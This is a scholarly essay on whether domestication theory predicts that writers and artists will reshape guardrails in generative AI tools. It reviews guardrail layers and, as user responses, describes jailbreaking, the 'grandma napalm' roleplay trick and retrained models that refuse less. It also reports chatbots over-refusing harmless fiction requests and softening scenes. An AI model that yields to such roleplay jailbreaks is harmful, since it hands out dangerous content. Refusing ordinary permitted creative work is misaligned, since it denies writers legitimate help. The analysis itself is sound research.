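# Does domestication theory predict that users will reshape AI guardrails in creative tools?

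## Guardrails in creative tools and the idea of domestication

Domestication theory, used in media studies and in science and technology studies, describes how people bring a new technology into their lives, give it a meaning and a routine, and change both the technology and themselves. British researchers developed it around 1990 by studying families with televisions, telephones and home computers. Generative AI tools, which produce text, pictures or video from a written request, pose a problem those researchers did not have, because the tools come with guardrails, built-in limits on what they will produce. The theory might predict that writers, illustrators and film-makers will reshape these limits as they adopt the tools, or that most will work within the limits as they find them, or it might make no prediction.

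For example, a crime novelist drafting a chapter with a chatbot might ask for a scene in which a nurse poisons his patients, told from the nurse's point of view. She wants dread and self-justification, not pharmacological detail. The chatbot declines, saying it can't assist with harming patients. Later she asks an image tool for a cover sketch of an empty hospital bed with blood on the sheet, and it produces a spotless bed in warm morning light. Neither request would help anyone cause harm.

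### The path of a request

Guardrails come in several kinds, and a novelist using the tool will find it hard to tell which one affected the result. A refusal is the model's own reply declining a request. A filter is a separate check that blocks a prompt or an output, whatever the model would have done. A default constraint is a preset tendency or setting, such as a cheerful tone or a polished style, that shapes the output without blocking it.

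Her request may first go through a prompt filter, which can be a list of forbidden words or a small model trained to sort text into allowed and disallowed. A word list cannot distinguish a poisoning in a novel from a real one. A trained classifier does better, but it works with probabilities, so the provider has to choose a threshold. A strict threshold blocks more of the dangerous requests, but also more requests from novelists.

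If the request passes, the provider's software places hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt, ahead of the user's words. Either the provider or a company that has built a writing app on the provider's model writes these instructions, which may tell the model to keep fiction suitable for teenagers or not to imitate living artists. Two apps that run the same model can therefore treat the same scene differently. Some image services also rewrite the request at this stage, adding or removing details before the image model receives it, so the blood could disappear from the sheet without any refusal.

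The next guardrail is in the model itself. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, then train it further on examples and ratings of good and bad replies, including refusals. This leaves a tendency in the model's numerical weights that extends to requests resembling the training examples. The model can therefore refuse to write a poisoning scene even if nobody wrote a rule against one. It can also refuse a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one, which researchers call over-refusal. When the model doesn't refuse, the same training can still change what it writes. For example, it may write the scene but have the nurse hesitate, repent and call a doctor.

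An output filter checks what the model has made. An image service may withhold a finished picture after checking it, and a chatbot may stop a reply after part of it has appeared. Because generation usually involves some randomness, the filter may block a picture on one attempt and allow one made from the same prompt on another.

Default style is the least visible of these limits because the tool shows no message about it. The reassuring ending and the glossy light may come from the training data, from raters who preferred them, or from a setting the provider switched on. A novelist whose nurse character comes back full of remorse may well assume that the tool lacks imagination and never suspect a limit.

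The provider's usage policy is a published document that lists forbidden uses. Developers train models and design filters around its categories, and the provider can cite it as grounds to warn a user or close an account. The policy underlies the built-in limits but is not one itself, because publishing a rule does not block a request.

| Layer | What the novelist sees | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
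| Prompt filter | A warning, and no attempt at the scene | The provider, sometimes the maker of the app |
| Hidden instructions | A refusal or a tamer scene, with the cause out of sight | The provider or the maker of the app |
| Training | A refusal in the model's own words, or a softened scene | The developer, or anyone with the skill to retrain a downloadable model |
| Output filter | A missing picture, or a reply that breaks off | The provider, or the user who runs a model on her own machine |
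| Default style | A finished result in the wrong mood | Often the user, through a setting or an instruction |
| Usage policy | Usually nothing, until a warning arrives | The provider |

A user who cannot tell which layer stopped her cannot tell who could change it either.

### Taming a technology

The best-known statement of domestication theory is a chapter by Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (1992) in *Consuming Technologies*. Haddon explains in *Roger Silverstone's legacies* (2007) that the name is a metaphor taken from the taming of wild animals. A new device is strange and slightly unsettling, and a household either makes it familiar or fails to. Haddon, who worked with Silverstone on later projects, traces the approach to studies of how families watched television and to research on what people express through their possessions. The first project produced case studies of 20 nuclear families.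 Its researchers were less interested in individual motives than in how members of a household bargained with each other, made rules about a device and quarrelled over those rules.

Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley's central term is the moral economy of the household. They treat a household as a small economy tied to the larger one. Its members earn and buy outside, but at home they value things by their own standards, which grow out of family history, belief, taste and domestic politics. When they bring a commodity home, they redefine it to suit those standards. Anthropologists had similarly argued that the meaning of money changes as it passes from the market into domestic life, and the 1992 chapter extends this argument to televisions, telephones and computers.

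The idea of domestication can apply beyond families. Haddon (2016), in *Análisis de la domesticación y estudio sobre el uso*, recounts how Norwegian researchers applied it to the places where computer hackers met, and how the term "professional domestication" was used in a study of small businesses. A novelist's work has a moral economy too. Crime fiction has conventions about what readers should get from a murder scene, and the novelist has views on cruelty that she would defend to an editor. A guardrail applies the provider's standards to work she already judges by these standards of her own. In the 1992 account, new media bring control problems into the home, and the household handles them by deciding who watches what. With a generative tool, a company that has never seen the manuscript has already set some of the controls.

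Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley divide domestication into four overlapping elements or phases: appropriation, objectification, incorporation and conversion.

Appropriation means taking a technology into one's own possession and use. Haddon's 2016 account applies the word to the negotiations and considerations that lead people to acquire a thing, and notes that the work starts earlier, when they imagine where it might fit. The novelist has to decide whether to subscribe at all, and to which service, and a reputation for squeamishness about violence may settle it. An illustrator who worries about what clients will think may weigh the same things and decline. (In human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with software, the word has another sense: adapting a technology to purposes its designers may not have planned.)

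Through objectification, people give a technology a physical and symbolic place. Whether a television went in the living room or the bedroom carried meaning. *Domestication and context*, an analysis of 55 articles from interior and technology magazines, adds that a new object rearranges the setting around it. People give software a place too. A novelist may keep the chatbot in a side panel of her word processor or in a window opened only for research. An illustrator may allow generated pictures in a folder of references but never in the finished work. *From Tutor to Confidant* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the four phases to the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university. It counts learning the conventions of conversation and building up a personal stock of prompts as objectification. On that reading, learning which scenes the tool will not write is part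 of how a writer gives it a place.

In incorporation, users fit the technology into their routines and schedules. The students' logs show this in 10,536 messages sent between December 2022 and January 2024. Use dropped during spring break, summer and the winter holidays, and the average session lasted 13.2 minutes. Those were early versions of ChatGPT, and much of the use was coursework. Fiction seems to follow a different pattern. Outlook Respawn's *Study Finds AI Fiction is Dominated by Power Users* (2026) reports on research into more than 500,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the top 2% of users generated over 80% of the fiction chats. One anonymous user produced thousands of variations on a single fan-fiction prompt. A casual user might meet a guardrail once and forget it, but someone with that kind of habit has to deal with it as part of their daily work. Because of this skew, a count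 of conversations describes a small group of habitual users far better than it describes writers in general.

In conversion, users bring the technology back into public through display and talk. The novelist may thank the chatbot in her acknowledgements, hide it from her editor, or tell a festival audience that it would not let her kill any characters. Ammari and colleagues treat students' dealings with university rules on AI as conversion. Conversion matters more for guardrails than it did for televisions, because users who compare notes learn that others share their annoyances. Heuser and Vulpius (2026), in *Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again*, studied such talk through an online ethnography of two Reddit forums, one for ChatGPT and one for the image generator Midjourney. They distinguish three modalities of domestication among early adopters and argue that these could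 influence how other people take up generative AI. The title alludes to a workaround that early users shared as a joke. However, people who post on enthusiasts' forums are an unusual sample, and the study covers the first phase of public use, several generations of models ago.

Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley argued that once a household incorporates a home computer, the computer changes "much more than the routines of the household" do. The passage concerns the computer's uncertain status as a games console, teacher or aid to work. A family could turn a homework machine into a games machine without altering the hardware. So when writers in this tradition call a technology "transformed", they may mean that its uses and meaning changed while the object itself stayed the same.

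The same chapter separates the biography of an individual object ("my computer") from that of the product (the Olivetti M24) and that of the generic technology (computers). The family's Olivetti had its own biography after the sale, but a chatbot on a provider's servers mostly does not. The novelist has her own chat history and settings, but the underlying model also serves everyone else, and the provider can replace it overnight. She may then have to start taming it again. This fits the theory well enough, since Haddon (2016) stresses that domestication is continuous and sometimes ends in rejection. Haddon (2011), in *Domestication analysis, objects of study, and the centrality of technologies*, prefers to call domestication a "framework" or an "approach", which leaves open how much it predicts.

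### Scripts and configured users

Domestication research begins with the user. Two concepts from the same years begin with the designer.

Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist of technology, defined the concept of the script in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). She argues that designers imagine future users with particular tastes, skills and motives, and build these assumptions into the technical content of the object. Like a film script, the object sets out the actors, the space and the action. Real users may decline the role designed for them or define another for themselves.

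One of Akrich's cases is a solar lighting kit that French industry designed for less-developed countries, with the backing of a government agency. The designers chose non-standard plugs and sealed batteries, and left out a separate switch, so that nobody could interfere with the system and damage it. The contractor who installed the kits forbade users to call a local electrician. In Africa, Akrich found that people could not easily fit the wiring to the size of their rooms, could not buy the right batteries or tubes outside the capital, and often struggled to turn the light on or off. The kit, she wrote, "would tolerate only a docile user". Each of the designers' and contractor's decisions had a sensible reason, but the designers had to satisfy their clients, the donor agency and the receiving government, and gave much less weight to the people who used the lights.

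Guardrails closely resemble this. A provider cannot see who is typing, so it designs for a user who might be malicious or fourteen years old, and it also has to satisfy regulators and newspapers. A novelist using the tool then faces restrictions designed for that other user.

Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist, spent eighteen months as a participant observer at a microcomputer manufacturer and described the study in John Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). He uses "configuring the user" to mean defining who the users are supposed to be and "setting constraints upon their likely future actions". He looked closely at usability trials, in which the company tested how people got on with a new machine. His term refers to an activity of the firm, whereas Akrich's refers to something in the finished object. If a chatbot responds to the poisoning scene with a crisis line number,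 its maker has configured the novelist as a person in danger.

Many scholars took up Woolgar's concept, as Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams observe, and some of them objected that it gives the designer too much power. *Reconfiguring the user*, an ethnographic study of a software development method that involves users throughout, argues that users and employers also configure the designers. Silverstone and Haddon (1996), in *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies*, hold that users complete a design by domesticating it.

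### Two senses of "as designed"

Accepting a guardrail "as designed" can mean accepting whatever the filter blocks and the model declines on a given day. It can also mean accepting the provider's purpose in adding the guardrail.

DeSanctis and Poole (1994), in *Capturing the Complexity in Advanced Technology Use*, offer terms for the difference. They studied workplace information systems, including software that helps groups make decisions, and separated a system's structural features from its spirit. The features are the specific rules and capabilities it offers, and the spirit is the general intent behind them, meaning the values and goals they serve. People can use a feature faithfully, in keeping with the spirit, or unfaithfully, which DeSanctis and Poole did not mean as a criticism.

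The refusal of the poisoning scene is a feature in this sense. Judging by the kind of usage policy that providers publish, its spirit is to keep the tool from helping anyone hurt people. If the novelist explains that the scene is fiction and needs no method, and the chatbot then writes it, she has got past the rule as it first operated while respecting its purpose. Someone who does want the method might find an innocent-looking request that passes every check, which would defeat the purpose without breaking the rule as it operates. Talk of users "getting round" guardrails tends not to distinguish between these two people.

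Spirit is hard to define, and information-systems researchers have argued over it. In *A Foundation for the Study of IT Effects*, Markus and Silver respond to critics who found the concept inconsistent with the sociology on which DeSanctis and Poole drew. They recast features and spirit as three concepts: technical objects, functional affordances (roughly, what a tool lets a particular group of users do) and symbolic expressions (what it communicates to them). In *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, Orlikowski (2000) departs further from DeSanctis and Poole. She argues that people enact structures as they use a technology, rather than finding them already built into it. If Orlikowski is right, the novelist can neither follow nor violate the chatbot's spirit, because it has none apart from the practice that the novelist and other users develop around it.

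A guardrail that limits blood in pictures might exist to keep users safe, to comply with an app store's rules, or to protect the company's reputation with advertisers, and users often cannot find out which. The idea of a rule's spirit is still useful where the provider has published its reasons, but otherwise a claim that users respect that spirit is partly a guess about why the company made the rule.

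### Five responses

The novelist whose scene the chatbot declined can respond in five ways. The first is acceptance, which means using the tool within its guardrail without trying to change the result. She takes the remorseful nurse and moves on to the next chapter. The second is self-adjustment, which means changing her own request, subject or style to fit the guardrail. She lets the death happen off the page and asks for the morning after. The third is a workaround, which gets her the blocked result without changing the guardrail. She rewords the request until the chatbot writes the scene she originally wanted. The fourth is alteration, which means changing the guardrail through a setting, a modified model or pressure on the provider. The fifth is exit, which means switching to another tool or using none.

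Of these, only alteration reshapes the guardrail. A workaround changes how people use the tool, but even if thousands of them share it, the next writer who types the original request still gets the original refusal. Self-adjustment changes the book and, over some years, may change the writer. That matters a great deal to domestication theory, which holds that people change along with their technologies, but the tool stays the same. Acceptance changes nothing. Exit removes the user from the guardrail's reach. If enough people leave, the provider may loosen the rule, but only the loosening would count as alteration.

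Some cases fall near the borders between these categories. Rewording a prompt is self-adjustment if the writer gets a different scene, and a workaround if she gets the scene she first wanted. Asking once for a bleaker tone works around a default for one reply, whereas saving that preference alters the default for her account. A writer who leaves a commercial chatbot for a downloadable model that someone has retrained to refuse less has exited the first tool and is using an altered guardrail in the second. The commercial provider's rule still applies to its other customers.

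These labels describe what happens to the rule as it operates. They don't describe whether the user respects its purpose, so a workaround can be faithful to that purpose and an alteration can be hostile to it. A novelist who turns on the provider's own switch for mature fiction has altered the guardrail as its designers intended, so a count of such switches would be weak evidence that users reshape guardrails against the design.

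## The case that users will reshape guardrails

Historians and sociologists have collected many cases in which people put a technology to uses its makers never planned, and in some of them the makers went on to change the product. Anyone who expects writers and artists to reshape guardrails can build on that record. The argument draws on domestication research, the history of technology and human-computer interaction, and it has six premises:

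1. Designers work from a guess about who will use a tool and how, so every design reaches its users unfinished.
2. Users finish it. They judge the tool by the standards of their own home or trade, and adapt what does not fit.
3. Guardrails often fail to fit creative work, because providers design them with a different user in mind.
4. Chatbots and image generators are unusually easy to adapt, since people control them in ordinary language.
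5. Users share their adaptations, so one person's trick can become common practice.
6. Makers watch what users do and redesign their products in response.

Therefore, as writers, illustrators and film-makers domesticate generative tools, they will reshape the guardrails, first in practice and eventually in the product.

Without the last premise, the argument would predict only widespread workarounds, which leave the guardrail unchanged. A defender of the argument therefore has to show both that users are inventive and that their use changes products. The crime novelist's poisoning scene illustrates the misfit between guardrails and creative work, and over-refusal makes other cases likely, but measuring how often working writers run into them would require conversation logs.

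### Design that users finish

The idea that designs arrive unfinished comes from Silverstone and Haddon, who write that "design is completed in domestication" and that consumers "complete and rekindle the innovation cycle". Rekindling the cycle is a bolder claim than completing the design. A family that turns its homework computer into a games machine completes the design by giving it a use, but it rekindles the cycle only if what it does reaches the manufacturer and influences the next machine. Silverstone and Haddon hold that what people do with technologies at home affects future technologies as well as present ones.

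Silverstone and Haddon divide design into three activities. Designers create an artefact, which has to work and look appealing. They construct a user by building an image of that person into the object. They also try to catch a consumer, because somebody has to buy the product. In a generative tool, constructing the user and catching the consumer can conflict. A provider that markets its tool to a novelist as a tireless collaborator also gives her limits meant for someone else. If enough subscribers feel cheated, the provider has a commercial reason to reconsider those limits.

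Silverstone and Haddon use the term pre-domestication for a designer's attempt to anticipate where an object will be used and make it acceptable there. Their example is the radio, and they draw on Adrian Forty's history of its design. A British receiver from 1924 left its wires, valves and controls exposed. Later manufacturers hid these parts in wooden cabinets that resembled modern furniture, and later still in futuristic bakelite cases. The cabinets made the radio feel like part of the household, even though it was a strange device that brought outside voices into the living room.

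Similarly, a provider whose guardrails filter out gore has tamed its image generator for offices and classrooms before anyone there has tried it. But people use a general chatbot for crime novels, school essays and film scripts, and it is hard to see how one set of guardrails could suit them all. The radio example could also suggest that users will have less reason to reshape guardrails, since a manufacturer that anticipates the living room well leaves the household less to change, but a radio cabinet had to suit only one kind of room.

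Silverstone and Haddon also criticise Woolgar's study of the microcomputer company. They accept that firms configure their users, and add that much of this happens in manuals as well as in the machine. They object that Woolgar describes the disputes inside the company as open and uncertain, but then assumes the finished machine had a settled effect on its buyers, without establishing whether the configuring worked. They also think he adopts the company's picture of the user as an isolated person at a screen and keyboard, and leaves out the household, culture and economy in which that person is a consumer.

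Tests of guardrails can have the same gap. A provider can measure how often a filter blocks a given kind of prompt without learning whether the novelist then rewrites her chapter, asks a friend for a better prompt or cancels her subscription. This gap gives the case for reshaping only limited support, because Woolgar's failure to show that configuring users works is not evidence that it fails.

Silverstone and Haddon use CD-i, a multimedia player from the Dutch electronics company Philips, as evidence that a company can misjudge who will buy its product. Philips gave the player a remote control instead of a keyboard and made it look like a video recorder. The company at first favoured educational software, and early market research wrongly identified "self-developers" as the likely first buyers. The actual buyers wanted other software, and Philips had to rethink its strategy radically after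 the launch. They influenced the product because they were not the people Philips had designed it for.

The research on CD-i's users covered four cases, and Silverstone and Haddon offer it only as an illustration. In two of the cases, the buyer had passed the machine on or abandoned it within six months. The main complaints were dull software and the lack of full-motion video. Any influence these two buyers had on Philips came from giving up its machine.

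### Hackers and the Trondheim researchers

Researchers in Trondheim, Norway, helped develop domestication theory at the same time as the British group, and they connected it to the question of why technologies take the form they do. Merete Lie and Knut Sørensen edited the Trondheim school's best-known collection, *Making Technology Our Own?* (1996). Hetland's *Internet Between Utopia and Dystopia* draws on this tradition to define domestication as a two-way process, in which people adapt an innovation to their everyday life and also adapt their everyday life to the innovation.

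That second direction weakens the argument, because a Trondheim researcher could count the novelist's own adjustment as domestication just as readily as a change to the tool.

The hackers in the same collection are a better example of reshaping. Haddon (2006), in *The Contribution of Domestication Research to In-Home Computing and Media Consumption*, cites Håpnes's chapter for the strategies that hackers developed at their meeting places, individually and as a group. The chapter's subtitle is "How hackers transform computers into subcultural artefacts". *‘Illegal Guys’*, a history of the cracking scene in north-western Europe in the 1980s, applies the same idea to home computers. Crackers, mostly adolescent boys from middle-class families, removed the copy protection from commercial games, and their way of using a computer set them apart from other people.

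Copy protection resembles a guardrail in that the maker builds a limit into the product and some users want it gone. Once a cracker had removed the protection from a game, friends with no technical skill could receive a copy without the limit. A downloadable model that someone has retrained to refuse less spreads in the same way. Users of a chatbot that runs on a provider's servers have no copy to alter, so the hackers' example supports the argument much better for downloadable models than for commercial services.

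Domestication can also happen on a much larger scale than a hackers' club. *Fishing for Fun and Profit?* (Brosveet and Sørensen, 2000) discusses the "national domestication" of multimedia in Norway. If a whole country can domesticate a technology, then a campaign for a law on what image generators may produce might count too. That would make the prediction easier to satisfy, but the people doing the reshaping would include legislators and campaigners who may never have used the tool.

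### The car on the farm

Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, give a detailed history of how people in the American countryside reopened the settled design of the car. They used the social construction of technology, a model Pinch had developed with Wiebe Bijker. According to the model, different social groups give the same artefact different meanings, a condition called interpretative flexibility. In time one meaning and one form usually prevail, which the model calls closure. Earlier work with the model had dealt mainly with the design stage, but Kline and Pinch studied whether users could bring the flexibility back after a design had settled, as the car's basic layout had by 1909.

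Many rural people were hostile to the car at first. It panicked horses and killed chickens, and its drivers were mostly rich visitors from the city. Farmers called it the "devil wagon". In 1905 some of them ploughed up roads near Rochester, Minnesota, and in 1909 others dug ditches across roads near Sacramento and trapped thirteen cars. The hostility faded after manufacturers, who had run out of wealthy city buyers, introduced cheaper cars that could handle country roads. Ford's Model T, introduced in late 1908, sat high off the ground and was easy to repair. By 1920, 30 percent of farm households owned a car, compared with 24 percent of other households.

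Meanwhile, some farmers were using their cars to power farm equipment. In 1903 George Schmidt of Kansas advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker*, a farm paper, to block up the rear axle and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others powered cider presses and washing machines in the same way, and one rancher used a Cadillac to run his sheep shears. In Maine in 1915, tax assessors could not decide whether one man's car was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery.

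The practice was common but far from universal. In an oral history project with 23 New York farm families, seven recalled that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, a pickup truck or a source of power. It also depended on skill and on who saw themselves as skilled. Farm men took pride in being able to repair and redesign machines, and nearly everyone who reconfigured a car was a man. Kline and Pinch found one exception, a woman farmer who used her car to pull a hay rake in 1918.

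When the *Rural New Yorker* surveyed seven car makers in 1906, six firmly opposed running farm machinery from a jacked-up car, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential gear. The seventh was equivocal. But accessory firms brought out power kits as early as 1912 and advertised them heavily from 1917, when the war had left farms short of labour and horses. One company in Minnesota sold a $35 kit that took power directly from the crankshaft, so the farmer no longer had to jack up the car. Kline and Pinch counted 22 companies making kits that converted a car into a tractor.

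Ford's position changed as its product range grew. For years its magazines printed stories about farmers who sawed wood and ploughed with the Model T, which suited the slogan "the universal car". By 1916 the company was telling dealers they would lose their dealerships if they converted Ford cars into trucks. It began selling its own truck in 1917 and told dealers not to sell truck kits. Sales of the kits rose anyway, and in 1918 Ford warned that converting a car would void the owner's warranty. Late that year a tractor makers' association asked the federal War Industries Board to ban the manufacture of conversion attachments.

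Kline and Pinch think that better tractors and trucks probably did more than any of these threats to end the practice. Many farmers could not afford the new machines during the hard years of the 1920s and 1930s and kept using their cars for everything. Cheap federal loans later helped them buy equipment. By the early 1950s they had stopped using their cars to grind grain and plough, and closure had returned.

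Manufacturers developed the new tractors and pickup trucks partly in response to the farmers, but the car itself went back to being a passenger vehicle. If guardrails follow the same course, a novelist might eventually get a separate writing tool with looser limits on violence, while the general chatbot still declines to write her poisoning scene.

The pattern extends beyond cars. Kline found that American farm families first resisted electricity and then adapted it to rural culture. Kline and Pinch cite histories in which radio amateurs helped turn radio from a point-to-point service into broadcasting, and in which telephone callers gradually persuaded the industry that the telephone was for socializing as well as business. *User-made Immobilities* (Kanger and Schot, 2016) distinguishes five roles that users played in the spread of the American car: producer, legitimator, intermediary, citizen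 and consumer. But all these histories start from technologies that survived and changed, so they cannot show how often users try to reshape a product and fail.

The car was also easier to reshape than a hosted chatbot. A farmer owned his Model T, so Ford could not remove the pulley, whereas a provider can withdraw a workaround from every user at once. Car makers resisted changes mainly because a farmer might damage his own engine, a risk he could choose to take. A provider may worry about harm to other people or bad publicity, and a customer's willingness to take a risk does not resolve either concern.

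### Tools that invite adaptation

Researchers in human-computer interaction regard this kind of adaptation as a normal part of using software. Dourish (2003), in *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies*, counts both changing a program's settings and using it in unplanned ways as appropriation. Dourish argues that appropriation is normal, based on studies of work which found that people improvise from moment to moment with whatever their surroundings offer. Software is part of those surroundings, so people continually repurpose it too.

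One of his cases comes from an engineering organisation that was planning a bridge. The engineers kept finding project documents that fit several categories in the official filing scheme, or none. One engineer decided to file a document under Drainage "even though that's not where it belongs". Work groups wrote their own amendments by hand on printed copies of the official list. This was a problem for the organisation because another group would have to find the same documents, perhaps years later.

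Dourish and his colleagues responded with a prototype called Macadam, which treated the filing scheme as a stack of translucent sheets. The official categories were on the bottom sheet. A project, a work group and an individual could each lay changes on top, and the system could display the documents with or without any of these sheets. Each group could therefore have its own scheme without destroying the one everybody else relied on.

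A commercial chatbot also works in layers, with the user's saved preferences on top. In Macadam, people could rename or move the official categories in their own view, but in a chatbot, the provider and the app maker decide which of the lower layers a user's preferences can affect. The chatbot may follow a preference for bleak endings but refuse a request to describe a poisoning in detail.

Dix (2007), in *Designing for Appropriation*, connects this research with domestication. He writes that when people email web links to themselves instead of using bookmarks, it shows that "the technology has been domesticated", because they understand it well enough to use it in their own way. He contrasts such open tools with an espresso machine, which does one thing so well that it is hard to imagine another use for it. He also proposes seven guidelines for designers who want to leave users room. A chat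 box or image prompt meets most of these guidelines, but the guardrails behind it meet few.

| Dix's guideline | The chat box or image prompt | The guardrails behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow interpretation: leave some elements without a fixed meaning | Users can type anything and decide what the result is for | The provider decides what counts as too violent or too sexual |
| Provide visibility: let users see how the system works | Results appear quickly, but users cannot see how the model reached them | Filters and hidden instructions are mostly out of sight |
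| Expose intentions: explain the purpose behind the rules | Seldom an issue | A policy may give general reasons, while a particular refusal often gives none |
| Support, not control: help with a task without dictating its steps | Users choose the order and can start again at any point | A block halts the task at that step |
| Plugability and configuration: let users combine and adjust the parts | Users can save instructions and move text or pictures between tools | Some settings are adjustable, but the provider keeps others fixed |
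| Encourage sharing: help users pass on their methods | Anyone can copy and paste a prompt | Workarounds spread as easily as other prompts |
| Learn from appropriation: study what users do and redesign | Providers can analyse how people use the service | They can use the same analysis to loosen a limit or to close a workaround |

Users can keep trying new prompts but can adjust little about the guardrail itself, which favours workarounds over alteration. Salovaara (2008), building on Dourish, observes that users often adapt tools by changing how they use them and even how the tools are configured. With a hosted chatbot, changing how they use it is far easier than changing its configuration.

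Dix also gives a reason to doubt that users will obey a closed control. He accepts that people must operate some systems, such as safety-critical ones, exactly as the designers intended. But he thinks users will inevitably bypass controls if they do not understand why the controls are there, and mentions Chernobyl. He recommends explaining the intention, so that cooperative users can break a rule while preserving its purpose. He describes a salesman who enters a phantom order to reserve stock for a loyal customer and withdraws it later. The salesman breaks the system's formal rules to help the company sell. Similarly, the novelist who asks for a murder scene without a method works around the guardrail while preserving its purpose.

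The most useful example for the argument is Dix's account of onCue, a desktop program from the dot-com years. When a user copied some text, onCue guessed what kind of thing it was and offered relevant services, such as a phone lookup for a name. When one enthusiastic early user wanted to look up a name that was not in any document, he would open an empty document, type the name and copy it. The designers had not foreseen this. When they learned of it in an interview, they added a box to the next release so that users could type the text directly.

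In this case, one user's workaround led the designers to alter onCue. But the user only wanted more of what onCue already offered, so the designers had nothing to lose by helping him. A writer who coaxes a blocked scene out of a chatbot wants something that the provider has chosen to withhold or that its guardrail blocks by mistake. A provider is most likely to respond as onCue's designers did when the block is a mistake.

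Dourish and Dix were advising designers, not forecasting what users would do. Dix admits that design principles are hard to validate and says a fuller theory would be valuable. Tchounikine (2017) later proposed a theoretical account in *Designing for Appropriation* that considers, among other things, how people use several tools together. This matters for guardrails because a writer who meets a refusal in one chatbot may already have another open, and switching to it is easier than changing the first chatbot's rules.

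### Jailbreaking, roleplaying and "what if"

Of the studies that apply domestication theory to generative AI, the one by Heuser and Vulpius deals most directly with guardrails. They identified three modalities on the Reddit forums r/chatgpt and r/midjourney: jailbreaking, roleplaying and playing "what if". Jailbreaking is a workaround in which people use prompts to get a model to produce what its guardrails should prevent. Roleplaying means having the chatbot take on a character, and playing "what if" means using the tools to explore imaginary situations.

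Heuser and Vulpius describe the whole process as collaborative and playful. Much of what they observed was "nontelic", meaning people did it for its own sake rather than to complete a task. This play produced new genres of content and helped users start to understand the technology. Users were domesticating generative AI and also using it to do so.

Jailbreaking was part of how these users adopted the tool. They explored its limits together and, in doing so, learned what kind of thing it was. The students Ammari and colleagues studied also began by experimenting, guided at first by public talk about ChatGPT and increasingly by their own needs. If testing a tool's limits is an ordinary part of getting to know it, many more people may do it than would call themselves hackers.

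Dourish recounts an older study of Buttons, a system that office workers could tailor for themselves. It succeeded only once they shared an understanding that the organisation allowed tailoring, that it would not break the system, and that colleagues would not take offence. A forum can similarly reassure its members that their peers accept what they are doing, even when a provider's usage policy forbids it. It also saves effort, since a member can copy a prompt that took somebody else an evening to find.

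Yet forum posts are poor evidence of how widespread any of this is. An ethnography can describe a practice closely without measuring how many users take part in it, and users who accepted a refusal and carried on working had nothing to post. The forums may not represent even the early adopters. Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann (2026), in *Who uses general-purpose AI?*, report that the priorities of ChatGPT's early adopters varied widely with their needs, abilities, motives and patterns of use.

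It is also unclear whether playful habits carry over to paid creative work. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, reports on a two-year engagement with a group that shared AI-generated images. Most members seemed to share them for entertainment or as a social experiment, and only some did so to explain prompts or compare models. For such users, a refusal can be part of the fun. A novelist with a deadline has a stronger reason to want the scene that the tool refused to write, but she gets no pleasure from spending an afternoon rewording prompts. She may instead borrow what more playful users find.

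Providers can also find the workarounds that users share publicly on forums such as r/chatgpt. A provider may respond to a popular jailbreak as onCue's designers responded to the empty document, or as Ford responded to the truck kits. The joke in Heuser and Vulpius's title, in which a chatbot plays a grandmother who tells a bedtime story about making napalm, is an obvious candidate for Ford's approach. A provider has good reason to close a route to weapon instructions even if nearly everyone uses it as a joke. It risks much less by giving in to users who complain that a chatbot won't write a murder for a crime novel.

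## The case that users will mostly work within guardrails

Sixteen of the 23 New York farm families in Kline and Pinch's history apparently did not remember anyone using a car for farm work. Someone who expects writers and artists to work within guardrails can accept the whole history of the farm car and still cite those families, because the claim is about what most users do most of the time. On this view, most users will accept what the tool gives them or adjust their requests, and some will leave. Workarounds will remain a minority habit, and guardrails will change when providers decide to change them.

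The case draws on research into how companies steer their customers, experiments on defaults, and domestication theory itself. The theory supports the case because people can fit a technology into their daily routines without challenging its design.

### Barred routes and warning labels

Woolgar's account of configuring the user, in his chapter in Law's collection, treats a machine as a text that designers write and users read. Readers can in principle interpret a text in any way, but its organisation makes some readings much easier than others. A machine's organisation likewise makes its intended purpose easy to see. The user, he writes, learns to find "an adequate puzzle for the solution which the machine offers". On this view, a novelist who discovers that a chatbot writes good banter but weak murder scenes will start using it for banter.

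The company Woolgar studied made microcomputers mainly for schools, and it backed up the intended reading with hardware. Users who tried another way into the machine found the case closed, with a label warning of live parts. Breaking the seal on a disk drive voided the warranty. One replacement drive came with a list of forbidden actions and a support line number, which directed users who were unsure back to the company, where staff could correct them.

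These measures seem to have made people wary of handling computers. A student on a summer placement at the company recalled always feeling deterred from taking the cover off a computer, and was surprised to find the engineers' machines open on their desks. Staff also told a story about a school that left its new computer in the box for up to four months because nobody dared to unpack it.

Woolgar observes that when a novice has trouble with an established product, the user is likely to seem at fault. In one usability trial he describes, a woman called Ruth had to connect a printer to a computer. She compared the instructions with the sockets and decided that she must be "extremely thick". The task was impossible because the testers had given her a lead for an earlier range of computers. The testers were in the room and could admit their mistake, but a novelist working alone has nobody to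 tell her why an AI tool has softened her poisoning scene for the third time. She may conclude that she is bad at writing prompts.

The trials did lead to changes. When one subject misunderstood a diagram on page 34 of the guide, a technical writer redrew it. The new diagram showed users how to read the machine correctly, but the machine stayed the same. Some engineers doubted that asking customers for more input would help, since customers knew only about existing products.

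Woolgar concedes that configuring users never rules out "unexpected and uninvited uses". He expects people inside the company to regard such uses as bizarre, and he heard staff trade "atrocity stories" about what customers had done to the machines. A provider that records every workaround as misuse would be taking a similar view, and would struggle to distinguish a crime novelist from someone planning a poisoning.

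A chatbot gives its provider means of control that a sealed case did not. The warning label stayed on the box and was the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot refuses at the moment of the attempt, responds to the particular request and often gives a reason. It may also offer to write something else, such as the morning after the death. If the novelist accepts, her next request is one the chatbot suggested.

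The penalties also differ. Ford's threat to void a warranty had no effect on a farmer until his car broke down, and he kept the car either way. If an AI provider suspends a novelist's account, she loses the tool, her saved instructions and perhaps the only copy of a long exchange about her plot. With a manuscript half finished, she may avoid testing a limit even when she could do so safely.

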